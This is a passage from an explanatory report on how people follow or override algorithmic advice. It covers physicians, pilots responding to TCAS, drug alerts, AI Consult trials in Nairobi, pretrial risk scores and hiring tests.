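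The same gap in the evidence can lead people to keep overriding good advice or to stop overriding bad advice. ESMT Berlin, the business school where both researchers work, points out that people may systematically override advice for reasons other than algorithm aversion.

The doctor in the model is a somewhat naive statistician. In the example where 5% of patients have cancer, better software would recommend 140 biopsies per 1,000 patients and worse software 220. A doctor who knew those figures could tell the two apart by counting recommendations, without seeing any biopsy results. Missed cancers also tend to be discovered eventually, though perhaps years later and at another hospital.

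### When physicians see every outcome

People may not learn from results even when they see all of them. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, asked 223 physicians, recruited online, to imagine treating a rare disease with a drug still under development. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The physicians chose whether to treat each patient and immediately saw whether the patient recovered, even when they had chosen not to treat.

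The labels were wrong, because the drug worked equally well in both groups. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients recovered, compared with 20% of untreated ones. In the second, with 118, the drug was useless and 70% recovered either way. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100. The correct answer was the difference between the two recovery rates, and *Doctors vs. Algorithms* gives these averages:

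| | Share treated | Rated effectiveness | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, "high sensitivity" | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Experiment 1, "low sensitivity" | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Experiment 2, "high sensitivity" | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Experiment 2, "low sensitivity" | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians' own treatment choices made the wrong labels look right. At the treatment rates in the first experiment, a physician would see about 19 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients recover but only 14 of the others, because more of the first group got an effective drug. To discover the error, the physician had to compare the treated patients in the two groups.

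In the second experiment, a physician would typically see 16 treated patients recover in the "high sensitivity" group and 8 in the other. Those recoveries look like successes unless the physician notices that untreated patients recovered just as often. In both experiments, the average rating for the "high sensitivity" group was close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Some physicians may have been rating that percentage and ignoring the untreated patients.

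The first experiment is weaker evidence of a failure to learn than it seems. A physician who treated 27 patients in one group and 17 in the other would, by chance, see the groups' recovery rates differ by at least 14 percentage points about a third of the time. Sixty patients were too few to rule out a modest difference between the groups, so it was reasonable for the physicians to give the labels some weight. Their judgment in the second experiment is harder to excuse, because they rated a useless drug as moderately effective or better.

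Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the physicians may have deferred to the AI because the disease was invented and they knew nothing else about it, and that nobody told them whether the system had been validated. The physicians' attitudes towards AI, and how reliable they thought this system was, made no significant difference to how often they treated patients. The effect may not be specific to AI, since the team had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public when it did not explicitly attribute the labels to AI.

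These results can be reconciled with the finding that people turn away from an algorithm after seeing it err. People who watch a forecasting model see how far off each prediction is. In the drug experiments, no single patient proved a label wrong, because a patient with low sensitivity can still recover. People may trust an advisor much longer when its mistakes show up only in comparisons between groups than when each mistake is obvious on its own.

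### How deviation changes over months of use

Judges have relied less on risk tools as they gained experience with them. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) examines felony sentencing after courts introduced a score predicting future offending. The score led judges to give longer sentences to defendants with higher scores and shorter sentences to those with lower scores, but judges appeared to use it less over time. In separate work on Kentucky, Stevenson found that judges first moved towards a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back.

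Biased learning could produce this drift. A judge who follows advice to release a defendant before trial may later hear that the defendant was arrested again. A judge who overrides the advice and keeps the defendant in jail cannot find out that release would have been safe. The mistakes a judge hears about therefore come mostly from following lenient advice. Researchers have the same difficulty, known as selective labels, when they try to work out whether the judge or the advice was right. But judges might also have returned to old habits, and the drift alone is not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

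People may also pay less attention to advice that is always there. In Noti and Chen's *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022), 1,096 people recruited online each estimated how likely 50 defendants were to break the terms of their release. Participants accepted about 31% of an algorithm's advice when its estimate followed every one of their own, and 68% when it appeared for only a random selection of defendants. These are averages over all the cases, so they do not show whether acceptance fell gradually.

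Use of an advisor can also decline within weeks, as it did in the emergency department trial described earlier.

### Why short trials can mislead

If people change how they treat an advisor, a short trial may measure a benefit that does not last. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, most of them in medicine, and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. They propose comparing four groups at the same point in time. Suppose the results are:

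| Doctors who | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Have never had the software | 70% |
| Are using it for the first time | 78% |
| Have used it throughout | 74% |
| Used it until now and have just lost it | 66% |

New users do 8 percentage points better than people who have never had the software (the immediate effect), and long-term users do 4 points worse than new users (the habituation effect). The global effect is therefore a gain of 4 points, which is what a hospital should expect after the software has been in use for some time. A trial that ended after the first few cases would measure only the immediate effect, which is twice as large.

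The effects can also be the reverse of those in the table. If new users do worse with the software and long-term users do better, a short trial could lead a hospital to reject a tool that its doctors only needed practice with.

These effects do not show why people changed. A benefit that fades could mean that doctors have started following wrong advice or ignoring right advice. Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviews to find out, and counting deviations separately for right and wrong advice would also help.

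A longer trial can still misestimate the benefit of constant use if researchers decide at random, case by case, whether to show the advice. Suppose software is right 80% of the time, and constant use would eventually make doctors agree with it 20 percentage points more often. In a trial that shows the advice in half of the cases, doctors get half the exposure, so in Wang and Baiocchi's model their agreement rises by only 10 points. That adds 6 points of accuracy, because 8 of those points are agreement with right advice and 2 are agreement with wrong advice. Constant use would add 12, so even a very long trial would underestimate its benefit by 6 points. If doctors instead grew tired of the software's mistakes, the trial would overestimate the benefit.

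Wang and Baiocchi recommend a "stepped double wedge" design. Researchers randomly assign people to have the software throughout, never have it, start using it at different times, or start with it and lose it at different times. This provides all four groups at each stage. But in simulations where doctors increasingly agreed with the software, the design needed between about 175 and 3,700 decision-makers to estimate the average benefit more accurately than randomising case by case. It needed the fewest when earlier use changed behaviour most. A hospital with 30 doctors could not run such a trial alone. The design also assumes that people do not influence each other, although doctors who work together often discuss their tools.

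### Losing the skill to spot bad advice

Long-term users may also become worse at the task itself. Wang and Baiocchi measure this with the skilling effect, which compares people who have just lost the software with people who never had it. In the table above, the effect is a loss of 4 points, which would indicate deskilling. They call the evidence for deskilling nascent. The studies they cite include an observational study of endoscopists exposed to AI during colonoscopies (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) and a paper by Liu and colleagues (2026). According to its title, AI assistance "reduces persistence and hurts independent performance".

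Noticing when an advisor is wrong is also a different skill from working well without one. Medical Economics reports a simulation in which 20 primary-care doctors handled AI-drafted replies to patients, and all but one sent at least one reply containing an error. This does not show that they would have caught more errors before they started using AI. To find out whether use erodes the ability to notice errors, researchers would have to give the same wrong advice to long-term users and comparable new users.

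An operator might not notice becoming worse at catching an advisor's mistakes. Suppose the advisor is right 95% of the time, and the operator used to catch half of its mistakes but now catches a fifth. The operator makes only 1.5 more wrong decisions per 100, and may never learn about some of them.

Advice can also improve people's own judgement. In the experiment on defendants, participants who received advice made their own estimate before seeing it. Participants who never received advice were at least as accurate as the algorithm in 52% of cases. For first estimates, the figure was 58% among those who saw advice every time and 62% among those who saw it only when a second algorithm predicted that it would help. Noti and Chen conclude that well-timed advice helps people learn, though it is hard to infer the effects of years of use from 50 cases.

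## Effects on safety in aircraft and hospitals

Most deviations from safety advice have no visible consequence, because most of the dangers it warns of would not have caused harm anyway. To measure the harm that deviations cause, researchers need a very large number of cases, a simulation, or a substitute for harm, such as expert reviewers' opinion that a decision was wrong.

The FAA warned, in a circular quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, that pilots who respond late or reluctantly to the collision avoidance system TCAS could greatly reduce its protection or even cancel it. The actual effect on safety depends on which commands pilots fail to follow.

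### How US pilots respond

In *Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to Collision Avoidance System Resolution Advisories*, Londner and Moss analysed 80,955 encounters in which the first TCAS command was to climb or descend. US radar stations recorded these encounters between 2008 and 2016, mostly around large airports. They left out encounters that began with level-off commands or other adjustments of vertical speed, because some of the recordings did not distinguish between the two. About 31% of all the recorded encounters began with a command to climb or descend.

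They counted a pilot as responding if, within 15 seconds, the aircraft was moving in the commanded direction at 400 feet a minute or more. TCAS commands 1,500, so this test accepts many responses that the EUROCONTROL radar study would have scored as too weak. Most pilots who passed it probably exceeded the minimum, though. *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories* (Londner and Moss, 2017), an earlier version of the study, reported that responding pilots' peak rates averaged 1,622 feet a minute in climbs and 1,308 in descents.

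| Encounters | Share of total | Pilots responded |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 56% |
| Command to climb | 64% | 44% |
| Command to descend | 37% | 77% |
| Command reversed the aircraft's vertical motion | 35% | 29% |
| Approach to parallel runways | 32% | 45% |
| Reversal on a parallel approach | 16% | 7% |

Pilots landing on parallel runways can often see the aircraft beside them, and TCAS tends to issue unnecessary commands during these approaches. Obeying a command to climb also means abandoning the landing. In 92% of the parallel approaches on which pilots did not respond to TCAS, it had commanded them to climb.

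The overall figure of 56% probably overstates deliberate compliance. If an aircraft is already descending at 700 feet a minute when TCAS commands a faster descent, it counts as complying even if the pilot does nothing. In one common group of such encounters on parallel approaches, the response rate was 99.98%.

To find out which features of an encounter mattered, Londner and Moss built a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which variables depend directly on which others. For example, business jet pilots might respond less often than airliner pilots only because they meet other aircraft in different circumstances. If so, aircraft type would not help predict the response once the circumstances were known, and the network would need no arrow from aircraft type to response.

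Software proposed several arrangements of the network's arrows, and Londner and Moss chose one that fitted the data well without being too complicated. In this arrangement, a pilot's response depended directly on five things: whether the command reversed the aircraft's vertical motion, whether the aircraft was on a parallel approach, whether the command was to climb or descend, how far away the other aircraft was, and the aircraft's own vertical speed. The first two had the most influence. The network provides a table of response probabilities for every combination of the five, which predicted what pilots did more accurately than any single rate could.

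### Why an average understates the risk

Londner and Moss measured the value of TCAS by the risk ratio:

risk ratio = probability of a near mid-air collision with TCAS / probability without TCAS

In a near mid-air collision, two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. A risk ratio of 0.2 would mean TCAS prevents 80% of these events, and a ratio above 1 would mean it causes more of them than it prevents.

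The radar recordings contain too few dangerous encounters to calculate this ratio. Londner and Moss therefore simulated almost four million encounters from a model of US air traffic. The model is designed to produce many dangerous encounters, each weighted to reflect how rare it is. They analyzed only the encounters in which the first corrective command was to climb or descend. These made up about 20% of the total by weight but accounted for 88% of the risk that would exist without TCAS.

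The risk ratio was higher if pilots responded 66% of the time than if they always responded. Londner and Moss then replaced the flat 66% with the probabilities from their table, which also averaged 66% across the simulated encounters. The risk ratio rose by a further 21% when both aircraft had TCAS and by 11% when only one did. Pilots were now less likely to respond in the encounters where responding would have helped most.

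A simplified example shows how this works. Take 100 encounters, half of them more dangerous than the rest, and assume that a pilot who follows TCAS always avoids a near-collision:

| | 50 safer encounters | 50 more dangerous encounters | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-collisions expected without TCAS | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Actual response rate | 76% | 56% | 66% |
| Near-collisions at the actual rates | 0.24 | 2.20 | 2.44 |
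| Near-collisions if pilots responded to 66% of each kind | 0.34 | 1.70 | 2.04 |

The true risk ratio is 2.44/6, or 0.41. Someone who knew only the average response rate would calculate 0.34 and think TCAS is safer than it is. The 2017 version of the study compared four assumptions about pilots, and the estimated risk likewise rose at each step from perfect compliance to response rates that varied with the encounter.

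The size of the effect is uncertain. The simulated encounters in which responding helped most were typically between aircraft flying level and head-on. Londner and Moss took the response rates for these from real encounters with the same values of the five variables. Some of those real encounters were routine, such as departures from parallel runways, where pilots could probably see the other aircraft and safely ignore TCAS. If pilots respond more often when the danger is real, the 21% figure is too high.

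The simulation also gave pilots no way to avoid a collision except by following TCAS, which exaggerates the danger of not responding. But every simulated pilot who responded did so on time and with the expected acceleration, so the results leave out the risk from late or weak responses.

Many TCAS commands are unnecessary. Londner and Moss cite an analysis of US radar data in which 51% of resolution advisories came when the aircraft were safely separated by 500 feet of altitude. In their own recordings, excluding parallel approaches, aircraft also often passed each other at about the standard vertical separations of 500 or 1,000 feet when pilots did not respond. In many of those encounters, the pilots were probably continuing as planned.

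Pilots who don't follow TCAS commands raise the risk of collision on average, even though most failures to respond do no harm. The harm is concentrated in rare encounters such as the one over Überlingen.

### Harm after overridden drug alerts

Researchers look for harm in hospital patients' records because hospitals have no equivalent of the simulated encounters used in aviation. Five of the 23 studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed did this, and all five found more adverse drug events (injuries caused by a drug) after inappropriate overrides.

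One of the five studies, by Wong and colleagues, took place in six intensive care units at a Boston hospital between July 2016 and April 2017. Doctors and other prescribers overrode 88.5% of alerts of the types studied. Two pharmacists judged 2,448 of the overrides against criteria set in advance and found 81.6% appropriate. If the patient had received the drug, a reviewer summarised what happened next, and two others decided whether the drug had caused harm. These two did not know how the pharmacists had judged the override.

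The researchers found 56 adverse drug events, which were about six times as common after inappropriate overrides as after appropriate ones. The difference remained after they allowed for patients' age, sex and degree of organ failure.

This does not prove that the inappropriate overrides caused the extra harm. In 52 of the 56 cases, the drug was only a possible cause, and patients in intensive care can become confused or develop an abnormal heart rhythm for many other reasons. At least 36 of the events were a prolonged QT interval, a change in the heart's electrical activity that can lead to a dangerous rhythm. The pharmacists' criteria included the patient's QT interval before the override. Patients whose interval was already long may therefore have been more likely both to have an override judged inappropriate and to cross the threshold for an adverse event, regardless of the drug's effect.

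The study also compared inappropriate overrides with appropriate ones, not with alerts that doctors followed. It therefore cannot show how many of the 56 events would have happened if doctors had followed the alerts, or what harm patients might have suffered without the drugs.

Two related studies also link harm to inappropriate overrides. *Evaluation of Harm Associated with High Dose-Range Clinical Decision Support Overrides* (Wong, Rehr and colleagues, 2018) examined warnings about high doses in intensive care. According to Poly and colleagues, doctors overrode 93% of these warnings, reviewers judged 88.8% of the overrides appropriate, and adverse events were more common after the inappropriate ones. AHRQ PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017) summarises a retrospective study that drew on more than 47,000 overridden alerts. The vast majority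 of overrides were appropriate and harmless. The researchers found that adverse drug events were more likely after inappropriate overrides, but there were only seven events, too few for a precise comparison.

The evidence suggests that inappropriate overrides of drug alerts increase harm, but not that overrides increase harm on average. Most overrides in these studies were appropriate, and none measured what would have happened if doctors had followed every alert.

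### Radiologists with and without AI predictions

Comparing people who receive advice with people who do not avoids some of these problems, because researchers don't have to guess what the doctors would have done without it. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, described earlier, AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance, partly because radiologists gave the predictions too little weight.

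The experiment measured how well radiologists interpreted images but did not track what happened to patients, so it shows that people can waste useful advice without showing that patients come to more harm when their radiologists discount an AI.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

The most detailed recent evidence on patients comes from Penda Health, which runs primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Penda's advisor, AI Consult, uses a large language model to check the clinician's notes and point out possible mistakes.

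In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues had physicians review 1,469 records from July to September 2024. Clinicians using this first version of the system had to click a button to get advice. The advice on managing patients agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases, but clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62%. Some were right to do so, since physicians found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of cases.

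Penda then redesigned the tool to run in the background during every visit. A green mark means no concerns, a yellow bell means there is advice the clinician can choose to read, and a red alert warns of a serious problem. The clinician has to acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but does not have to change anything.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without this version in 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Penda had randomly assigned half of the clinicians at each clinic to the tool. For the others, the software ran silently and recorded the alerts they would have seen, which made it possible to tell how often clinicians would have fixed a problem without a warning.

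At first, the alerts had little effect. Between 35% and 40% of visits ended with at least one serious warning unresolved, whether or not clinicians could see the alerts. Penda's staff checked the red alerts and found them generally good, so they began coaching clinicians and showing them how they compared with their colleagues. By the end of the study, the share of visits with an unresolved warning had fallen to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts, but remained at 40% among those who could not.

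Even then, clinicians did not act on many of the alerts. In the group with the tool, about 35% of visits started with a red (serious) alert and 20% ended with one, so more than half of the visits that started red may have ended red. The exact share is unknown because some visits turned red only later. An unresolved alert does not show whether the clinician rejected the advice, failed to read it or never saw it.

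To measure errors, 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 sampled visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. After the coaching began, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. For treatment errors, that is a fall from about 57% of visits to 49%. During the first month, the reductions were only 6% and 4%, and both could have been due to chance. This suggests the tool helped more once clinicians paid attention to it, but Penda had also improved the tool's speed and instructions in the meantime.

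Visits with unresolved warnings also had more errors:

| Final alert | Visits with diagnostic errors | Visits with treatment errors |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% |
| Green | 21% | 34% |

The red alerts were therefore informative but far from perfect. Reviewers found a significant treatment error in about two-thirds of the visits that ended with a red alert about treatment, and in about a third of those that ended in green. The reviewers often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. They also judged only what clinicians had written, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may have been in record-keeping.

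The tool had no detectable effect on how patients felt. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. This difference could be due to chance, and more than 60% of patients did not respond. Patients' reports may also be a poor measure of care, because patients who had received inappropriate drugs were less likely to seek care elsewhere, perhaps because they had wanted the drugs.

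An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen may have died because the tool's advice was ignored. The tool had issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. It is not clear that the clinician saw them, because red alerts did not appear reliably early in the study, when the death occurred. In the group without the tool, a young adult with chest pain died after the software had recorded similar warnings without displaying them. Korom and colleagues found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, funded the study and helped to analyse it.

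### A randomised trial of patient outcomes

To measure the effect on patients, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues later randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult between April and July 2025 (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). The trial's main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription.

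Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. However, the two groups had different mixes of clinics and clinicians. After adjustment for this, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. That difference could still be due to chance, as the results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool to one more.

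A panel of six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They considered the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of cases, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. Clinicians followed it fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel judged the clinicians' decisions justified in only 284 cases.

Those decisions include the 195 in which clinicians followed the advice fully. Even if the panel judged all 195 unjustified, it must also have judged at least 521 of the 805 full or partial departures (65%) unjustified. In the panel's view, clinicians therefore departed from the advice much more often than the quality of the alerts warranted.

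NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) reports that, in 2,000 visits that experts reviewed, clinicians with the tool were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. But the trial found no clear difference in whether patients with a fever received antibiotics correctly, or in how often clinicians started treatment for newly diagnosed high blood pressure.

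The trial may have found no measurable effect on patients because clinicians ignored so much of the advice. Unlike the earlier study, which included coaching, the trial added no incentives to use the tool. Another reason is that treatment rarely failed in either group. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

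The trial also compared clinicians who had the tool with those who did not, rather than comparing those who followed its advice with those who ignored it. If 400 of every 1,000 visits produced a red alert, and following the alert prevented a treatment failure in 1% of those visits, clinicians who followed every alert would prevent four failures and clinicians who followed half would prevent two. The trial's results are compatible with both, so they cannot show how much harm came from ignoring alerts. The effect of deviation on harm to Penda's patients was either too small to measure or went undetected.

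Some benefits may also be too rare or too slow to show up within 14 days. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer in Nairobi who heard an unusual sound in an infant's chest and credited AI Consult with helping to catch a possible heart defect. The officer said the child would have gone home without the tool. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis, and the child may need surgery. Agweyu and colleagues cite calculations that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions. The model in the trial, GPT-4o, is also much weaker than those available in late 2026. A newer version might give better advice, but patients would benefit only if clinicians acted on it.

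## Effects on results in courts, hiring, commerce and driving

When someone in the United States is arrested, a judge decides whether to release them before trial, often on condition that they pay bail. Many courts give the judge a recommendation based on a risk score computed from facts such as age and past convictions. To find out whether overriding the recommendation improves results, researchers need to know what would have happened if the judge had followed it. But they can see how defendants behave only if the judge releases them, which is known as the selective-labels problem.

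Suppose a judge and an algorithm would each release 80 of the same 100 defendants, but not the same 80:

| | Defendants | Offended before trial |
|---|---|---|
| Both would release | 70 | 12 |
| Only the judge would release | 10 | 4 |
| Only the algorithm would release | 10 | Unknown |
| Neither would release | 10 | Unknown |

The judge released 80 people, and 16 of them (20%) offended. If the algorithm had decided, the number would have been between 12 and 22 (15% to 27.5%). The records therefore do not show whether the judge or the algorithm chose better.

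Researchers sometimes assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same score. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) explain that this can be wrong because judges may jail people for reasons missing from the data, such as a gang tattoo. Stevenson and Doleac made this assumption when they simulated what would have happened if Virginia judges had always followed advice to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. They estimated that sentences would have been shorter and reoffending slightly higher. If the judges had good reasons, missing from the data, for imprisoning some of those offenders, reoffending would have risen more than they estimated.

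### Comparing strict and lenient judges

A better solution uses the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, applied it to 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges worked rotating shifts, so defendants were assigned to them almost at random, and each judge saw a similar mix of people. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

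Researchers can estimate how well the algorithm's choices would have worked by looking only at the defendants it would release. If one judge released all of them, the algorithm's misconduct rate would be the share who went on to miss court or be arrested again. If no judge is that lenient, researchers can extend the trend across judges. For example, if a judge who releases 80% of this group sees misconduct in 12% of those released, and one who releases 90% sees it in 13%, a straight line through the two points reaches 14% at a release rate of 100%.

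Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that judges would not appear better at predicting misconduct just by jailing more people. They found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and that 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. The 69% estimate is uncertain by about 28 percentage points either way. On average, misconduct among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm. With 83% of defendants released, that is about two more people committing misconduct per 100 defendants.

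This result depended on the random assignment of judges. Without it, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0% to 98%.

Angelova and colleagues also estimated that if the judges had released everyone, the misconduct rate among those released would have fallen from 15.9% to 14.7%. The number of cases would still have risen, from about 13 to about 15 per 100 defendants, because 100 people would have been released instead of 83. The extra 17 people would have added only one or two cases, which suggests that the judges were jailing people who were no riskier than those they released. The estimate is too imprecise to show that the jailed defendants were less risky.

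The judges might have had other goals, but the law allowed them to consider only the risk of misconduct. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates or only new arrests, or weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. Using a curve instead of a straight line also made little difference.

An earlier study by Kleinberg and colleagues, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, compared judges with a more sophisticated algorithm. In simulations, the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Rambachan later reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges want and found that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Letting an algorithm decide the cases where those mistakes occurred improved results, but whether it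 should replace judges in every case depended on how one valued the outcomes.

### What the better judges did differently

Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into two groups by how likely each was to do worse than the algorithm. Misconduct was 1.5 percentage points lower than under the algorithm in the better group and 3.5 points higher in the worse group. Some of this gap could be due to luck, since the researchers sorted judges by their results. But judges who did well in the first half of their cases also tended to do well in the second, so luck cannot explain all of it.

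The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates, at similar levels of risk, and for defendants with similar criminal records. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. The worse judges were less likely to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact was a strong sign of risk. They were more likely to release people whose files contained warnings that did predict misconduct, such as a threat to others.

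The worse judges were also about 10 percentage points more likely to set money bail, which requires guessing what a defendant can afford. The better judges were 9 points more likely to impose drug or alcohol conditions and 13 points more likely to order supervision. If those conditions reduced misconduct, the better judges may have chosen better conditions as well as made better predictions.

Irrelevant events may also have influenced the worse judges. After they heard the case of a person arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while awaiting trial, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges' release rate hardly changed after such cases, but the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

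Years of experience did not predict which group a judge belonged to. Judges who had been police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges, but this is weak evidence because the researchers tested several characteristics.

Public pressure can make judges follow advice more often without improving results. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024) that just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. They soon went back to following it about as often as before, and misconduct rates changed little.

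A recommendation can also protect a judge from blame. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright suggests that the recommendations changed how risky certain decisions were for judges, which fits the earlier model of operators who fear blame.

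### Randomised trials of a risk score

Two randomised trials have tested the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used tool that scores the risk of missing court, committing a new crime, or committing a new violent crime. A local formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The researchers randomly decided whether the judge would see it, but they computed it for every case, so they could also measure how often judges agreed with advice they had not seen:

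| | Dane County, Wisconsin | Four counties in Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Cases analysed | 1,891 | 9,855 |
| Judges agreed with advice they had not seen | 70% | 42% |
| Judges agreed with advice they had seen | 76% | 48% |
| Usually harsher when they disagreed | The tool | The judge |

These percentages come from the case counts in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) and the shares of cases in *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026). Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges in Dane County who saw the tool's advice followed it 70% of the time, but the trial's own table gives 70% as the agreement rate for judges who had not seen it. Those judges could only have agreed with the advice by coincidence, so most of the agreement among judges who saw it was probably coincidence rather than compliance. In both places, showing judges the recommendation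 raised agreement by only about 6 percentage points.

Randomisation also solves part of the selective-labels problem. Suppose each group has 100 defendants, and the same unknown number in each would offend if released. Judges without the tool release 75 people, of whom 15 offend. Judges with it also release 75, of whom 12 offend. The judges with the tool released three fewer people who offended and jailed three fewer who would not have, so they made six fewer mistakes, however many of the jailed defendants would have offended.

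In interim data from Dane County, seeing the tool's recommendation did not significantly change how often judges were wrong, and there was no good evidence that they knew when to override it. The tool alone would have required cash bail from more people who would have behaved well without it, and it would have made more mistakes overall about new violent crime. Llama 3, a 2024 language model given the same facts as the tool, was also harsher and less accurate than the judges.

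This seems to contradict the finding that most judges do worse than an algorithm, but the studies used different tools and compared them with judges in different ways. Angelova and colleagues adjusted the algorithm to release as many people as each judge did. Ben-Michael and colleagues judged the tool by its actual recommendations. It recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while judges who had not seen its advice required cash bail in 25%. Some of the tool's mistakes may therefore have come from where the county set the cut-off, rather than from a poor ranking of defendants.

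*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), the final report on the trial, found that the tool changed decisions but not what defendants did. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45% were released without having to pay when the tool was available, compared with 58% when it was not. But across all cases, 28% of defendants committed new crimes with the tool and 27% without it. The tool also had no significant effect on missed court dates, time in jail or racial fairness.

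Griffin and colleagues suggest two explanations. The scores did not separate high-risk from low-risk defendants well, and bail itself may have had little effect. They estimate that requiring bail, rather than releasing people without payment, would prevent misconduct by only about 5% of them. If showing judges the tool changes 6% of their decisions, and 5% of the defendants affected respond to the change, only about three outcomes in 1,000 can differ, so overriding even excellent advice would do little harm.

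In Utah, judges decided from files, without a hearing, and were generally harsher than the tool. Those who saw its recommendation released about 24% of people without cash bail, compared with 18% for those who did not. Whether this was an improvement depends on how one weighs the harm of requiring bail against the harm of a new crime. Imai and colleagues found that the greater the assumed harm of requiring bail, the stronger the case for showing judges the tool's recommendation.

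They also criticise risk scores for predicting only what a defendant would do if released. Two people may be equally likely to offend if released, but bail might prevent one from offending and have no effect on the other. If a judge overrides advice to require bail, only the first case risks a crime that bail would have prevented. The proposed "triage scores" would account for this difference. To apply the idea to past cases, the researchers must assume they know every fact that influenced both the judge's decision and the defendant's behaviour. Access to the judges' files makes this assumption more plausible but does not prove it.

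### Managers who overruled a hiring test

Employers, similarly, never find out how well rejected applicants would have done. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that hired people for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. An online test rated applicants green (best), yellow or red (worst). Managers saw the ratings but could hire whomever they preferred.

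The firms wanted workers who would stay. Half of those who left did so within about 99 days, often after several weeks of paid training. Workers hired after a firm introduced the test stayed longer, by about 15% in an early version of the analysis. Among workers who had left, greens stayed 12 days longer on average than yellows, and yellows 18 days longer than reds. The test was therefore informative, though managers might still have known something it missed.

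Hoffman and colleagues looked at exceptions, such as hiring a yellow applicant when a green one had applied and was not hired. Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, even after the researchers accounted for the test scores of everyone who applied. If managers had made exceptions only when they had good private information, those who made more of them should have hired people who stayed longer. In the firms that measured output per hour, the researchers found no sign that these managers' hires were more productive.

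The data cover 91,000 hires by 445 managers after testing began, but they do not show who received job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned down the job would appear to have overruled the test. A manager might also make more exceptions because the green applicants were unusually weak in ways the test did not measure. Hoffman and colleagues tried to limit both problems, but they did not randomly assign how much freedom managers had.

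Managers who overruled a hiring test more often got worse results, according to the study summarized in NBER's *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring* (2016). The summary goes slightly too far in stating that relying on test scores is a better way to identify workers who will stay than letting managers use discretion. The study does not show that every exception was a mistake or that a firm would do best by forbidding them all.

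### Products and packages

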